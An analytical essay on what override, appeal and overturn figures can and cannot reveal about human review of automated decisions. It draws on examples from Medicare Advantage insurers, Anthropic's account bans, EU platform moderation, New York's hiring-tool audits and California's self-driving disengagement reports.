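Reporting costs more when governments ask for the same information twice. When CMS planned to collect detailed data on coverage decisions and appeals every quarter, commenters pointed out that many items duplicated an annual report. CMS replied that it still lacked basic information, such as which services need prior authorisation, and that it expected to reduce other demands on insurers once it had complete data.

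### Ways to limit publication

There are several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each deals with some of the objections.

| Option | Objections it answers | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Give the full data only to a regulator or auditor | Fraud, misleading figures, identification, harassment, trade secrets | Cost and pressure on managers; claimants cannot use the data |
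| Publish after a delay | Fraud, if the checks have since changed; incomplete data | Identification, trade secrets, cost; old waiting times are less useful |
| Publish only totals above a minimum size | Identification; most harassment; some fraud | Cost and pressure on managers; problems in small groups stay hidden |
| Exempt organisations below a certain size or risk | Cost for small organisations | Every other objection, for the organisations that must publish |

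AHIP wanted the first option, arguing that confidential reporting would let CMS identify unusual insurers without misleading the public. CMS already takes this approach with some technical data. Under its 2026 proposal, insurers would publish their decisions and appeals but report only to CMS how much doctors and other insurers use their data connections. The EU's Digital Services Act combines the two approaches for the largest online platforms. These platforms may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public versions of their risk assessments and audits, but must give regulators the full versions and explain the cuts.

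This option works only if the regulator examines the data and acts on what it finds. The ICO consulted DWP for an inquiry into algorithms in welfare and social care, and later released extracts from its findings in response to a freedom of information request. A claimant who did not know about the inquiry would not have known to ask for them. Even a regulator that does its job well does not help someone decide whether to appeal unless it publishes at least the success rate and the usual wait.

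A delay should last only as long as its purpose requires. AHIP asked to delay posting annual figures from March to June so that late claims could be included. An agency worried about fraud might wait a year before revealing a threshold it no longer uses, but it has no such reason to hold back figures on waiting times, which claimants need while they are current.

Minimum group sizes protect privacy but can hide the results of the people for whom a system works worst. In the specimen report from the imaginary benefits agency, only 4 of the 10 testers who used screen readers found the appeal form within five minutes. These testers were volunteers, so the agency could publish that result safely. But if it applied a minimum of 11 to real claimants, a group of 10 blind people who had all lost their appeals would appear only in the total. The agency could combine data from several quarters until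 the group was large enough, or let an auditor examine the small groups and say publicly whether there was a problem.

The Digital Services Act exempts small companies from its ordinary transparency reports, based on their staff and finances. That test suits a small forum, but a company with ten employees can run software that screens a million tenants. For automated decisions, it would be better to base exemptions on how many people are affected and what they could lose.

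## What override and appeal figures can reveal

Override, appeal and overturn rates are the easiest figures for an organisation to publish, but on their own they rarely show how many of the automated system's errors reviewers catch or how many correct decisions they wrongly change.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Let e be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, h the catch rate and f the false override rate. Reviewers change a share h of the wrong decisions and a share f of the correct ones, so:

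override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong, so the error rate, e, is 5%. Because there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always gives the right one. Reviewer A catches 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions. Reviewer B catches 20% of the errors and wrongly changes about 4.16% of the correct decisions.

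| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 95 | 395 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 495 | 495 | 0 |
| Decisions left wrong | 195 | 795 | 500 |

Both reviewers override 4.95% of decisions, but A removes about three-fifths of the machine's errors, while B's agency would do better without review. Someone who knew only that the machine made 500 errors and the reviewer overrode 495 decisions could conclude that between 5 and 995 final decisions were wrong, depending on how many overrides were right.

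The total number of mistakes doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer tends to make. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are fraud flags, 500 of them against honest people. Reviewer A leaves 100 honest people accused and clears 95 fraudsters. Reviewer C demands stronger evidence before overriding a flag, and leaves 180 honest people accused but clears only 15 fraudsters. Both make 195 wrong decisions, but C leaves 80 more honest people facing a penalty. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about research on AI assistance, which usually reports people's accuracy and how often they agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people require.

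The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the reviewers. If a software update cut the machine's error rate from 5% to 1%, A's override rate would fall from 4.95% to 1.79% even though A worked as before. It would fall just as far if the machine stayed the same but A became careless, catching only 30% of the errors and wrongly changing 0.3% of the correct decisions.

### What a near-zero override rate proves

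Every caught error is an override, so the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the machine's error rate. If reviewers override 0.1% of decisions and the machine gets 5% wrong, they catch at most 2% of its errors, however accurate their overrides are.

But if the machine gets just 0.1% of decisions wrong, the same override rate is consistent with catching every error. Ghanem therefore proposes comparing the override rate with the measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is right over thousands of decisions but too harsh over a few hundred. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer has an 82% chance of seeing no errors in 200 files.

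Even if a rate proves that reviewers catch very little, it does not show why. They may be approving files without checking them, or they may be faithfully applying a bad rule, like the Michigan investigators who accepted averaged wages. Some corrections are also never counted. At the hypothetical bank, a reviewer might correct the applicant's income, run the software again and accept its second answer. The log would then record only that the reviewer agreed with the software.

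A higher override rate proves much less. For reviewers A and B, it rules out only catch rates above 99% (4.95% divided by 5%).

### Appeals as a self-selected sample

Appeal results seem to be better evidence than override figures of whether the original decision was right, because someone looks at the case again. But people hardly ever appeal mistakes in their own favour, so appeal figures cannot show how many fraudulent claims a benefits agency missed or how many unnecessary treatments an insurer approved.

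Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, shows how little appeals can reveal even about denials. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, found that in 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

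Insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, or about 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807). Nobody appealed the other 88.5%. The share of all denials that insurers would reverse on appeal is therefore between 9.3%, if they would have upheld every unappealed denial, and about 98% (9.3% + 88.5%), if they would have reversed every one. Narrowing that range requires further evidence.

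Neither extreme is likely. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the share below 80.7%. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, do not understand the letter, or decide that a $112 walker is not worth the trouble. Michigan reversed roughly 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

Selection can even make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrong, and decides every appeal correctly. At first, 30% of the wrongly denied people appeal and 2% of the rest, making 104 appeals, of which 90 (87%) succeed. The agency then puts a simple appeal form in every letter. Now 60% of the wrongly denied people appeal and 20% of the rest, making 320 appeals, of which 180 (56%) succeed. The overturn rate drops by 30 points even though the agency corrects twice as many wrong denials.

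### What a random sample adds

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) avoided the selection problem by drawing its own random sample of cases. The sample for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) came from denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 prior authorisation denials against Medicare's rules, and physicians examined those that depended on medical need. A denial counted as medically unjustified only if a panel of three physicians agreed that the patient needed the treatment.

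The investigators estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these within three months, equal to 2.8% of all denials. Most of those reversals followed an appeal. In the sample, every appeal against a denial that broke the coverage rules succeeded, but most such denials were not appealed.

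KFF found that more than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019 too. That is six times the Inspector General's estimate of the share of denials that were wrong, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. An appeal can succeed on documents that the doctor left out the first time, while the investigators asked whether the original request met the rules. Their estimate also depended on the records insurers supplied and on a disputed point of law. Many insurers had applied their own medical criteria, and the government's guidance did not make clear which were allowed. For example, one insurer refused a hand scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first.

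The 13.3% figure is also not the error rate of an AI system, because people and software both contribute to these denials and the national figures do not separate them. Among payment denials in the same study, the Inspector General traced some errors to staff who overlooked a document and others to badly programmed software. One insurer's system failed to send certain claims to a person for review, and the insurer thought the fault might have affected 163 more claims. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer in the programme, approved "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" in 2021. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence, though in tests the technology cut six to ten minutes from the average review. A bill in Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approved or denied with such technology, according to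 KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

### Why insurers give way

The overturn rate also depends on what the organisation gains or loses by reversing itself. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) compiles the Inspector General's figures for June 2024 on three kinds of care that patients may need after leaving hospital. The last two columns below apply the same bounds as before.

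| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Denials known to have been reversed | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The overturn rates range from 36% to 95%, but known reversals make up a similar share of denials for all three. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes from the 95% rate that insurers had refused some patients necessary care, and questions whether the denials nobody appealed were correct.

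KFF offers another possible explanation. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's public star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to reverse the denial for anyone who appeals. It might then reverse sound denials as readily as bad ones. Automatic outside review may also help explain why Medicare Advantage had a higher overturn rate than other kinds of coverage in insurers' first mandatory postings for 2025.

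Overturn rates are also weak evidence against a particular algorithm. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that half of the nursing facility requests went through naviHealth, a contractor that uses an algorithm. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, treats the 97% overturn rate on naviHealth's denials as a sign of how often such tools are wrong. But the rate for all the insurers together was 95%, and the 97% covers only the denials that people appealed. The contractor's higher denial rate (14%, against 11% where insurers handled requests themselves) is stronger evidence, although its patients may have had different needs.

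### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes three totals every six months: accounts banned, appeals, and bans reversed on appeal. For July to December 2025, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The current version, updated in July 2026, gives far larger numbers for January to June 2026. The table adds the two earlier periods, from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and a later Anthropic update.

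| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Known reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

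In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The higher overturn rate could mean that its detection systems were catching more innocent people, or that its reviewers had become better at spotting mistakes. A change in who was banned or who appealed could also have raised the rate.

The total mixes very different cases. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company may ban an account for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, for violating its terms of service, or because someone opened it from an unsupported location. A surge in location bans could change the overturn rate even if Anthropic handled the other cases just as well as before. The published definition has also widened. The page for 2024 mentioned only usage policy violations, whereas later versions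 include the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

Detection relies heavily on software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company uses versions of Claude as classifiers, each to detect a specific type of violation. The ban totals do not show how many bans a person approved first, so they cannot measure the classifiers' accuracy, just as the Medicare figures cannot measure the accuracy of an insurer's algorithm.

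A low overturn rate is as ambiguous as a high one, because an excellent appeals process and one that fails most innocent people can produce the same rate. Suppose that 3.3% of the 52,000 people who appealed in late 2025 were innocent and that reviewers recognised all of them. They would have reversed about 1,700 bans. If instead 20% were innocent, or 10,400 people, and reviewers usually deferred to the software and recognised only 16% of them, they would also have reversed about 1,700 bans, but about five out of six innocent people would have stayed banned.

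Future figures may be even harder to compare with these. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that Anthropic may ask people to verify their age or identity from July 8, 2026, and links the change to appeals by users whose accounts the company has flagged. People who run fake accounts probably won't upload a passport, but some innocent people who value their privacy won't either. The appeal rate could therefore fall, and the overturn rate could go up or down.

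### Why the two overturn rates cannot be ranked

The gap between the insurers' 80.7% and Anthropic's 3.3% for late 2025 does not show that the insurers make worse decisions or run a fairer appeals process. If everyone appealed, the insurers would reverse between 9.3% and 98% of their denials, and Anthropic would reverse between 0.1% and about 97% of its bans. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so either the insurers or Anthropic could have the higher share.

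The people appealing also differ. A doctor's office often files a patient's appeal, and may do so only when it expects to win, while a banned user fills in a form alone, and a spammer loses little by trying. The 80.7% also includes partial reversals, such as an insurer allowing 10 therapy sessions after first refusing 14, whereas an appeal over a banned account can't partly succeed because the account is either open or closed.

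A single overturn rate can support opposite conclusions. The European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems, and presents this as a success for the Digital Services Act. Those 50 million reversals helped the users concerned, but they also mean that the platforms made 50 million decisions they would not defend.

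### The smallest useful set of figures

An organisation that wants outsiders to be able to judge its human review needs to publish at least the following:

- the number of decisions and overrides, with results from either a random re-review or seeded errors
- the number of appeals filed, decided and won, for each main group of people and type of decision
- the median wait for a review and the longest wait
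- the count behind every percentage

In a random re-review, independent experts decide a sample of finished cases again without seeing what the machine or the reviewer chose. The sample must include decisions that reviewers accepted as well as those they overrode. Suppose an agency re-examines 100 of Reviewer A's 495 overrides and 400 of the 9,505 decisions that A accepted. The experts agree with 81 of the overrides and find 4 errors among the accepted decisions. Scaled up to all 10,000 cases, these results imply that A caught about 401 errors and missed about 95, a catch rate of 81%. The other 94 or so overrides were wrong, so A's false override rate was about 1% of the decisions the machine got right.

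For Reviewer B, the experts would agree with about 20 of the 100 overrides and find about 17 errors among the 400 accepted decisions, for a catch rate of about 20%. The estimates are rough because the experts find so few missed errors. Allowing for chance in the accepted sample alone, A's catch rate could be from 62% to 94% and B's from 13% to 29%. But these ranges are far apart, so re-examining 500 files is enough to distinguish two reviewers with identical override rates.

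Seeded errors, mixed with correct decisions, measure the two rates directly. They also make the ordinary override rate more informative, because rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the machine's error rate:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

For Reviewer A, that is (4.95% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 5%. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than the machine's real ones, h will be too high and this estimate of the machine's error rate will be too low.

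Publishing several figures together lets readers check one against another. The imaginary benefits agency in the specimen report rejected 12% of 2,000 fraud flags, caught 62% of seeded errors and wrongly changed 6% of correct decisions. The formula gives an estimate of 214 wrong flags (about 10.7%), of which reviewers would have missed about 81. Yet the agency had already reversed 120 findings on appeal, more than the estimated number missed. People may have won with new evidence, the seeded errors may have been too easy to catch, or the 6% (which came from only 100 files) may be too high by chance. Readers who notice the mismatch can ask the agency about each of these explanations.

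Appeal figures broken down by group show which groups are not getting errors corrected. Suppose two groups each receive 300 wrong denials, and only people with wrong denials appeal, always successfully. If 40% of those people appeal in one group and 4% in the other, 120 people get a correction in the first group and 12 in the second, although both groups have an overturn rate of 100%. The Inspector General found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. A reader would need each group's appeal rate and overturn rate to know whether appeals reduced that difference.

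Overturn rates also don't show how long reversals took. LeadingAge reports that appeals over nursing facilities took six days on average and that 17% took ten days or more, typically while the patient waited in a hospital bed.

Percentages can mislead when they are published without counts. KFF points out that an insurer reporting that 0% of its appeals succeeded may have rejected every appeal or received none. Denial rates can also exaggerate the differences between insurers. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, Humana 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member, Humana 2.2 and Elevance 3.0, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

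A regulator can re-examine a random sample of decisions if organisations will not. HHS OIG plans to review the medical records for a sample of requests for care after a hospital stay, which would help show how many unappealed denials were wrong.

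## What happened where such data were published

None of the laws covered so far requires organisations to publish their reviewers' catch rate, but several require related figures on appeals, complaints, audits or how people take over from machines. These cases show whether organisations comply, whether anyone can use the data, whether behaviour changes and whether anyone games the numbers.

### Health insurers' first postings

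A 2024 CMS rule required US health insurers to post figures by March 31, 2026 on how they had handled prior authorisation in 2025. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Each insurer must list the services that need prior authorisation and give the percentages of requests it approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, along with its mean and median decision times. Prescription drugs are exempt, and insurers may leave out the counts behind the percentages.

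In August KFF compiled the figures of 14 large insurers, which together cover about 71 million people in these programmes.

| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Lowest and highest insurer | 5% and 17% | 2% and 23% | 3% and 25% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Appeals that succeeded (standard requests) | 67% | 47% | 43% |
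| Median time to decide a standard request | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |

Most of the largest insurers seem to have complied. KFF looked for reports from insurers that together had 72% of all Medicare Advantage members, and found reports covering 69%. It could not find marketplace figures for CVS, which had about 5% of that market, though CVS may have posted them somewhere hard to find.

The published figures were often hard to find or understand. The Medicare Rights Center's *New Public Data on Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* describes a search for the figures of Humana, one of the largest insurers. Typing "prior authorization metrics" into the search box on the main page did not lead to the page of that name. The page came up directly only when the phrase was typed in quotation marks on Humana's site for doctors. Humana also sorts the figures by contract number, which few members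 know, and one contract can cover several plans. Some insurers gave times in hours and others in days. Some marketplace insurers posted only a national average, which may not reflect the state where a customer lives.

The results for Medicare Advantage differ from the federal figures for 2024, when insurers denied about 7.7% of requests and reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. The two sets of averages are calculated differently, so the difference doesn't show that insurers became much stricter in a year. The federal data include the number of requests, so each insurer counts in proportion to its requests. Most of the new postings lack those numbers, so KFF weighted insurers by membership instead. The choice matters because UnitedHealth, which denied a larger share of requests in 2024 than Humana or Elevance, also received far fewer requests per member. If all three had the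 same number of members, their average denial rate for that year would be 7.6% weighted by members and 6.2% weighted by requests.

Weighting probably explains only part of the gap. The 12% also excludes urgent requests and smaller insurers, and the 67% excludes appeals over urgent requests. In guidance that it appears to have added in early 2026, CMS tells insurers to combine every level of appeal, including outside review. The older overturn rate counted partial reversals, which some insurers may not have treated as approvals. KFF considers the individual insurers' denial rates similar to those it found before.

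One discrepancy remains unexplained. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026), a first look from April, quotes UnitedHealthcare's posted approval rate for Medicare Advantage as 95%. The August analysis gives the company a denial rate of 17% for standard requests, so a person choosing a plan could have formed a different impression depending on which figure they saw. For both figures to be right, urgent requests would have to make up about 70% of the total, even if UnitedHealthcare had approved all of them.

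It is too early to tell whether the postings have changed what insurers do. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, major insurers said that by April they had cut 11% of prior authorisations, but they had pledged to scale them back the summer before. Massachusetts offers better evidence that data can lead to change. In 2025 the state made insurers submit counts for each type of service, and published an analysis the following year. It then banned prior authorisation for many services from doctors in an insurer's network, including scans for people with cancer and some services with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy. The national postings could not have supported that decision because they combine all services.

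Nobody has shown that an insurer manipulated its figures, although it would be easy. Suppose an insurer denies 120 of 1,000 requests, or 12%. It then starts to require permission for a routine service that it always approves, and receives 1,000 more requests. Its denial rate drops to 6%, but doctors have twice the paperwork and patients get no extra care. A denial rate can also look worse without any bad intent, because some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, which removes easy approvals from the figures.

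CMS has started to fix some of these problems. Under its July 2026 instructions, a page does not count as public if visitors cannot reach it by ordinary navigation. Its proposed rule would require insurers to publish counts and use the same denominators, but it would not require separate figures for each service.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more information about human review than the American rule does. Online platforms must report how many complaints they received about moderation decisions, how long they took to decide them, and how many decisions they reversed. They must also describe the training they give moderators and their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must also report the number and qualifications of their moderators for each official EU language.

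Regulators have used these figures to ask companies specific questions. In May 2024 the European Commission requested information from X, formerly Twitter, because the company's latest report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than the previous one, and coverage of 7 EU languages, down from 11. The request did not require X to hire anyone, but users and journalists could see the decline too.

The error rates are harder to interpret because the Act does not specify how to measure error. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users complain about 5% of the wrongful removals and half of those complaints succeed, the platform reverses 2,500 removals. If it counted only these reversals as errors, it would report an error rate of 0.25%, when the true rate is 10%.

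The Act makes platforms send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. They attributed this partly to the database's structure, which did not fully suit what platforms had to report. The Commission has since introduced compulsory templates for transparency reports.

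AI developers now file these reports too, and the templates do not fit them well. In February 2026, Anthropic filed one covering May to December 2025 and noted that the format is "not always suitable" for a service like its chatbot. The report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, so its figures cannot be compared directly with the company's worldwide totals of bans and appeals, which also cover different months.

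People in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one such body's results from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, mostly about Facebook and Instagram, and about 12,400 were eligible. For each eligible case, it asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform's decision followed its own rules. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases (1,714 of 2,907).

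People choose which decisions to dispute, so that figure does not measure the platforms' error rate. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Many came from campaign groups that submit disputes in bulk, partly to document a pattern. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of these hate speech cases and in 48% of the others. It could review only a few account suspensions, fewer than 150, and disagreed with the platform in 35% of them.

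In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. If the centre had seen the content in all 10,285 cases, it could have disagreed with the platforms in 17% to 88% of them. Suspended users fared worst. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions, so most of these users could not get the independent check that the law provides for.

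Publishing such gaps may have put some pressure on platforms. The centre's first report, for November 2024 to August 2025, showed that YouTube had supplied no content. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a news report from the time, quotes YouTube's reply that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. YouTube and the centre then agreed on how to share it, and the centre's next report lists 227 reviewed decisions on content that YouTube had left up. The negotiations might have succeeded anyway, but the timing fits the argument that platforms find it hard to ignore bad figures once they are published.

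Appeals Centre Europe's decisions have had less effect on individual posts, because they do not bind platforms. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions in cases from three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The Act requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions they implement, but the centre still does not receive consistent information about the outcomes of its cases.

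### Audits, records and inventories

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary of the results. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but it does not measure human review. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

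Few employers have posted audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated tools.

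Many of the employers that published nothing may be acting legally, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules define this as relying only on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a person. An employer can avoid publishing by stating that its recruiters weigh the score as one factor among several, and outsiders cannot check whether they do. Employers with poor results have the most reason to claim this kind of human review.

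This makes the published results look better than they should. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the audits they collected were above 0.8, but those audits covered only employers that chose to publish. Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose the tool in the example above also considered 50 people who did not state their sex, and advanced 5 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below 0.8 once they accounted for missing data.

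The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and copying figures out of documents in different formats. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one, so researchers could follow a tool over time only if someone had saved a copy.

New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review by the state comptroller, reports that city staff found one problem in the postings of 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations,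 and its consumer and worker protection department has since gained a new commissioner and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

The law did change some behaviour, though perhaps not as the city intended. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. Whether this helps applicants depends on how biased the tools were and whether the recruiters who replaced them are any better.

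A firm duty and a deadline led UK public bodies to publish many more records under the country's transparency standard. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a government blog post, reports 59 published records, 53 of them added in the year after the standard became mandatory for central departments. The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records of all the tools that departments had identified by March of that year. It met the deadline, and the total reached 125, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The promise did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments, and it relied on departments to identify their own tools.

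The UK records describe human review but do not measure it, so they cannot show whether reviewers improved. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that officials evaluated the records' effect on public understanding and trust in March 2026, but it does not give the results.

US federal agencies have published long inventories of their AI uses, with many blanks. In the 2025 inventories, agencies classed 445 uses, or about one in eight, as high-impact, and only for these do they have to answer the questions about operator training and appeals. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone reported 215 of them, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent compilation, found that for each required safeguard, about seven in ten agencies had stated nothing. A safeguard may exist even where the inventory is blank, but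 a person who wants to contest a decision can't find that out from the inventory.

FedScoop reports that agencies vary a great deal in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this reflects the agencies' work or how they apply the definition of "high-impact". The Justice Department acknowledges that its inventory is incomplete because of legal limits on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. GAO had already found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it checked for 2022.

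### California's disengagement reports

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California used to publish a yearly count of "disengagements", the times when the car gave up control or a test driver took over. Journalists and investors used the data to rank companies by miles driven between disengagements.

The ranking depended on each company's judgement about which takeovers to count. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have managed alone. Google's first report, for the 14 months to November 2015, listed 69 safety-related takeovers in about 424,000 miles. Google had replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to decide which were necessary.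 This was a reasonable way to apply the definition, but it meant that the company's score depended partly on its own software.

Large swings in the figures were hard to interpret. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported 88 disengagements in about 18,000 miles in 2018, or one every 206 miles. The next year it reported 6 in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050, which put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company and the usual leader. The cars may have improved, or Baidu may have tested them on easier roads or counted fewer takeovers. The figures fit all three explanations, so they do not prove that Baidu gamed them.

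The measure also discouraged caution, because a company that told its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would report worse figures even though its testing was safer. The reporting duty covered only vehicles with testing permits, so it left out the commercial driverless rides that a growing number of people were taking.

California dropped the reports in new regulations on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department wanted data on actual performance, undistorted by companies' operational choices or conservative safety practices. It did not accuse anyone of cheating. It also describes the old rule more broadly than the Assembly does, saying that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Given this discrepancy, companies probably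 also varied in how they applied the rule.

Companies must now report several other events, including "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The company must state how long the car was stuck, what it tried first and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The California State Assembly notes that the department used to learn of such incidents only from social media and the news. The new reports describe fallback much better than the old count did, because they show how long people waited and what happened in the meantime.

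Companies must also report hard braking during testing. The rules define this as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. This definition leaves little room for judgement. Test drivers' takeovers still count if they respond to a system failure, and each company must decide what qualifies as a failure, so some reporting still depends on judgement.

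### Hospital report cards

The best evidence on gaming comes from heart surgery. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. The state adjusted the rates for risk, using patients' recorded illnesses to estimate how many would die. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reports that the death rate among bypass patients fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992. After adjustment for risk, the rate fell by 41%.

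Part of that fall may have come from changes in how hospitals recorded illnesses. If a hospital records more illnesses, its patients look sicker and its adjusted death rate drops, even if the same number die. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991. Some hospitals may just have started to keep proper records. Recording more illnesses also cannot explain the fall of about a fifth in the unadjusted rate.

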